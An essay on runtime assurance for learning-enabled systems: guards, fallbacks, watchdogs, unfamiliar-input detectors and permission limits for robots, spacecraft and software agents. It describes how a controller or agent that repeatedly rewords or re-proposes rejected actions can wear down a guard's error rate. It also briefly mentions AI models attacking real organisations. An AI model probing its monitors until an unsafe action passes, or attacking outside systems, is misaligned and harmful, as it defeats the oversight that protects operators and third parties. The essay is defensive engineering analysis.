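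*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can carry them out only if the guard allows it. The fallback doesn't need the controller's skills. For example, a delivery robot's brakes can prevent a collision even though they can't deliver a parcel.

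The guarantee can fail if the controller gets repeated attempts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a guard that examines each proposal separately and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe ones. If a controller keeps offering unsafe proposals until the guard accepts one, and the guard's errors are independent, the chance of an unsafe action is 40% within 10 proposals and 92% within 50. This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious, because many planning programs routinely generate another option when the guard rejects one.

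Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the guard work out the full set of safe actions from its own measurements, independently of what the controller proposes. The robot's speed cap works this way. If the limit is 1.3 metres per second, the guard rejects a command of 2 metres per second however many times the controller repeats it. The remaining risk is mainly in the distance measurement and the fallback. The controller must also be unable to operate the motors except through the guard.

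### Watchdogs and unfamiliar input

A guard that enforces limits intervenes only when the machine is close to breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues add an "AI watchdog" that gives earlier warning. It monitors the intermediate values that the network calculates in reaching each decision, unlike the watchdogs that Abbass and colleagues proposed, which invent tests.

The team recorded these values in simulated runs and fitted a statistical model linking them to whether the satellite met its pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. Given the values from a real run, the model estimates the chance of success. It also calculates an outlier score, which measures how much the values differ from those in the simulated runs.

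In orbit, the watchdog warned of the missed pointing requirement almost six minutes ahead, with a low outlier score. The situation was therefore difficult but familiar from simulation. The early warning is promising for forecasting, though it comes from one flight. The low score does not show whether the watchdog can detect something new, because a broken detector that always gave a low score would have produced the same result.

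Detectors of unfamiliar input usually compare each new input, or the network's internal response to it, with what was normal in training. For a single value, the simplest score is

|value − training average| / training standard deviation

An engineer might set an alarm for scores above 3. If the alarm checked each value separately, it would miss unusual combinations, such as motorway speed with a steering angle normal for parking, so practical detectors compare many values jointly.

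Another system, ThirdEye, cited in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, predicts a self-driving car's mistakes from attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann study a network that uses a camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the centreline of a runway. They combine statistical analysis with monitoring during operation to help meet European aviation guidelines.

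Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if dangerously unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of these but also 1% of ordinary inputs. For every 10,000 inputs, it will produce on average about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that runtime assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. With six minutes' warning, a satellite's operators might postpone an observation or switch to a simpler controller, but a car with half a second's warning can do little except brake.

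### When the guard is wrong

Engineers test guards partly in simulation, so a guard can have a reality gap too. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues acknowledge that a guard's guarantees no longer hold if the real machine differs significantly from the model. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared. The robot now needs 3.5 metres to stop, so if the guard intervenes only when an obstacle is 3 metres away, the robot will hit it at about 0.9 metres per second.

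The guard depends on only a few quantities, which engineers can measure directly. They can brake the robot on every floor in the building and set the guard for the longest stopping distance. The robot will then stop half a metre early on a dry floor, which is usually a minor drawback. Nobody could write such a short list of everything that affects a large neural network's decisions.

These measurements need to include the guard's computer. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) notes that both learned controllers and guards must run in real time on space-grade processors, which are typically outdated. If the robot's guard responded 0.2 seconds later, the robot would travel another 0.4 metres before braking. Engineers therefore have to test the guard on the real processor. Hobbs and colleagues say a later paper will give a full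 account of how their spacecraft's guards performed.

The fallback may also depend on the same equipment as the learned controller. If a satellite's reaction wheels stop responding, a fallback that uses those wheels won't help. Fault injection is a good way to find such shared weaknesses before flight.

Another objection is that detectors may miss the events that matter, because nobody has examples of those events to test with. A guard based on physical limits avoids part of this problem. The robot's guard, for example, doesn't have to identify an obstacle, because the robot must stop within the same distance whether the obstacle is a suitcase or a sleeping dog.

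But the guard's sensors still have to detect that something is there. Suppose a robot's camera can't distinguish an open doorway from a clean glass door. Wan and colleagues prove that any guard in this position must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the guard lets the robot drive into the glass, and β is the chance that it stops the robot at an open doorway. δ measures how much the sensor readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If δ is 0, a guard that stops the robot at 99% of glass doors must also stop it at 99% or more of open doorways.

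More training or computing power cannot change this, but an ultrasonic sensor would increase δ and allow both kinds of error to fall, because ultrasound reflects off glass. Engineers still have to realise that glass might be a problem, unless they fit several kinds of sensor as a general precaution.

### The cost of false trips

A guard can also ruin a mission by intervening when nothing is wrong. If a satellite's guard checks once a second and trips wrongly once in 100,000 checks, it will interrupt the satellite's work almost once a day on average. A false trip can also be dangerous, as when the company ispace lost its lunar lander after the software rejected a correct altitude reading.

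Engineers could require three bad readings in a row before the guard acts. This would prevent almost all false trips caused by brief, independent errors, but with one check a second it would also delay a necessary intervention by two seconds. That delay may not matter for a slowly turning satellite, but the robot would travel 4 metres in that time.

A better solution is often to make each intervention smaller. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a US Air Force research programme on satellite servicing. One aim is to develop guards that reduce hazards while letting the autonomous system continue its mission. For the same reason, Hobbs and colleagues recommend guards that adjust commands. If a satellite's planned turn would point its camera too near the Sun, such a guard could change the turn slightly, whereas a cruder one might put the satellite into safe mode and end the observation.

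Hobbs and colleagues note that a guard can't directly enforce some limits on torque and speed if it has access only to high-level commands, such as the directions in which a satellite should point. Such a guard therefore tends to intervene more often than necessary. A spacecraft's designers have to decide early which commands the guard can access.

### Machines with no safe place to stop

Runtime assurance is easiest when the machine can reach a safe state. A ground robot can stop, an aeroplane can circle at a safe height and a spacecraft can often move to a safe orbit. Reaching such a state takes more than cancelling the learned controller's command. For example, if the guard only blocks a command to accelerate, a robot already moving at 2 metres per second will keep moving.

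A lander close to the Moon's surface may have no safe state within reach. Returning to a low orbit would require it to gain roughly 1.7 kilometres per second. If it has only enough fuel for a velocity change of 100 metres per second, it can hover for about a minute before it has to come down.

Engineers can place the main decision earlier, while the lander still has enough fuel to return to orbit. During that period, the guard can apply strict limits and abort the landing if anything looks wrong. Once the lander can no longer return, the fallback could be a simpler landing program that aims for the flattest ground within reach. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of guard "reversionary" because it switches to another controller that can finish the mission. The guarantee has to last only a few minutes, until the lander touches down.

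This helps, but it provides less assurance than a robot's brakes do, because the simpler program also has to land on unfamiliar ground and may fail for the same reason as the learned one. Developers therefore need more evidence about the learned controller itself, perhaps from graded fielding on less dangerous parts of the mission.

### Limits for software agents

The robot's limit was a distance, but many limits people want to place on a software agent don't have a formula. No equation can determine whether a customer-service agent has misled someone, or whether a coding agent's change is what the programmer intended.

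Developers can still restrict an agent's authority with simple rules. They can give it read-only access to a database, block connections to outside computers or cap its spending at 100 dollars. Enforcing these rules doesn't require understanding the agent's reasoning. A working block on outside connections would have protected the real organisations that Anthropic's models attacked.

The closest equivalent of a safe state is often a saved copy. If a coding agent damages a project, developers can restore the previous version. But an email or a bank transfer, like the last stage of a landing, may be impossible to reverse. The guard can hold these actions until a person approves them, though this slows the system down.

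Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. If 50 agents each have a 100-dollar spending limit, they can spend 5,000 dollars on the same mistake, so the company also needs a limit on their combined spending.

For limits that require judgement, developers may use another language model as the guard. It can catch problems that no simple rule covers, but it is harder to trust because it is itself a learning system that nobody fully understands. If it is built on a similar model to the agent, the two may share weaknesses. The agent may also get many chances to reword a rejected request, so even a low error rate can add up in the way Wan and colleagues describe. A language-model guard is therefore better used alongside fixed permissions than in place of them.

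### Simulating the guard

Simulation is particularly useful for testing guards with simple, measurable limits. The robot's guard uses distance, speed and braking strength. Testing every combination of 100 values of each takes one million short simulations, which an ordinary computer can run quickly because the physics is simple. Engineers can add delays and sensor errors, then test more closely spaced values near the limit.

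Engineers can test the guard without the learned controller. Since the guard is supposed to work with any controller, they can replace the network with programs that always command full speed towards the obstacle or send random or rapidly changing commands. They also don't need realistic camera images if they have measured the distance sensor's errors separately. They can then check the simulated braking distances against a few dozen real stops on different floors.

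The results would still be useful after engineers retrained the network, as long as the robot's brakes, sensors and weight stayed the same. A heavier load could lengthen the stopping distance and require new measurements, even if the software had not changed.

However, a guard covers only the harms its designers turned into limits. A hospital robot with a perfect collision guard could still deliver the wrong medicine. It could also approach walls so often that the guard stopped it every few metres, leaving it safe but useless. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller, so developers still have to test whether the learned system can do its job.
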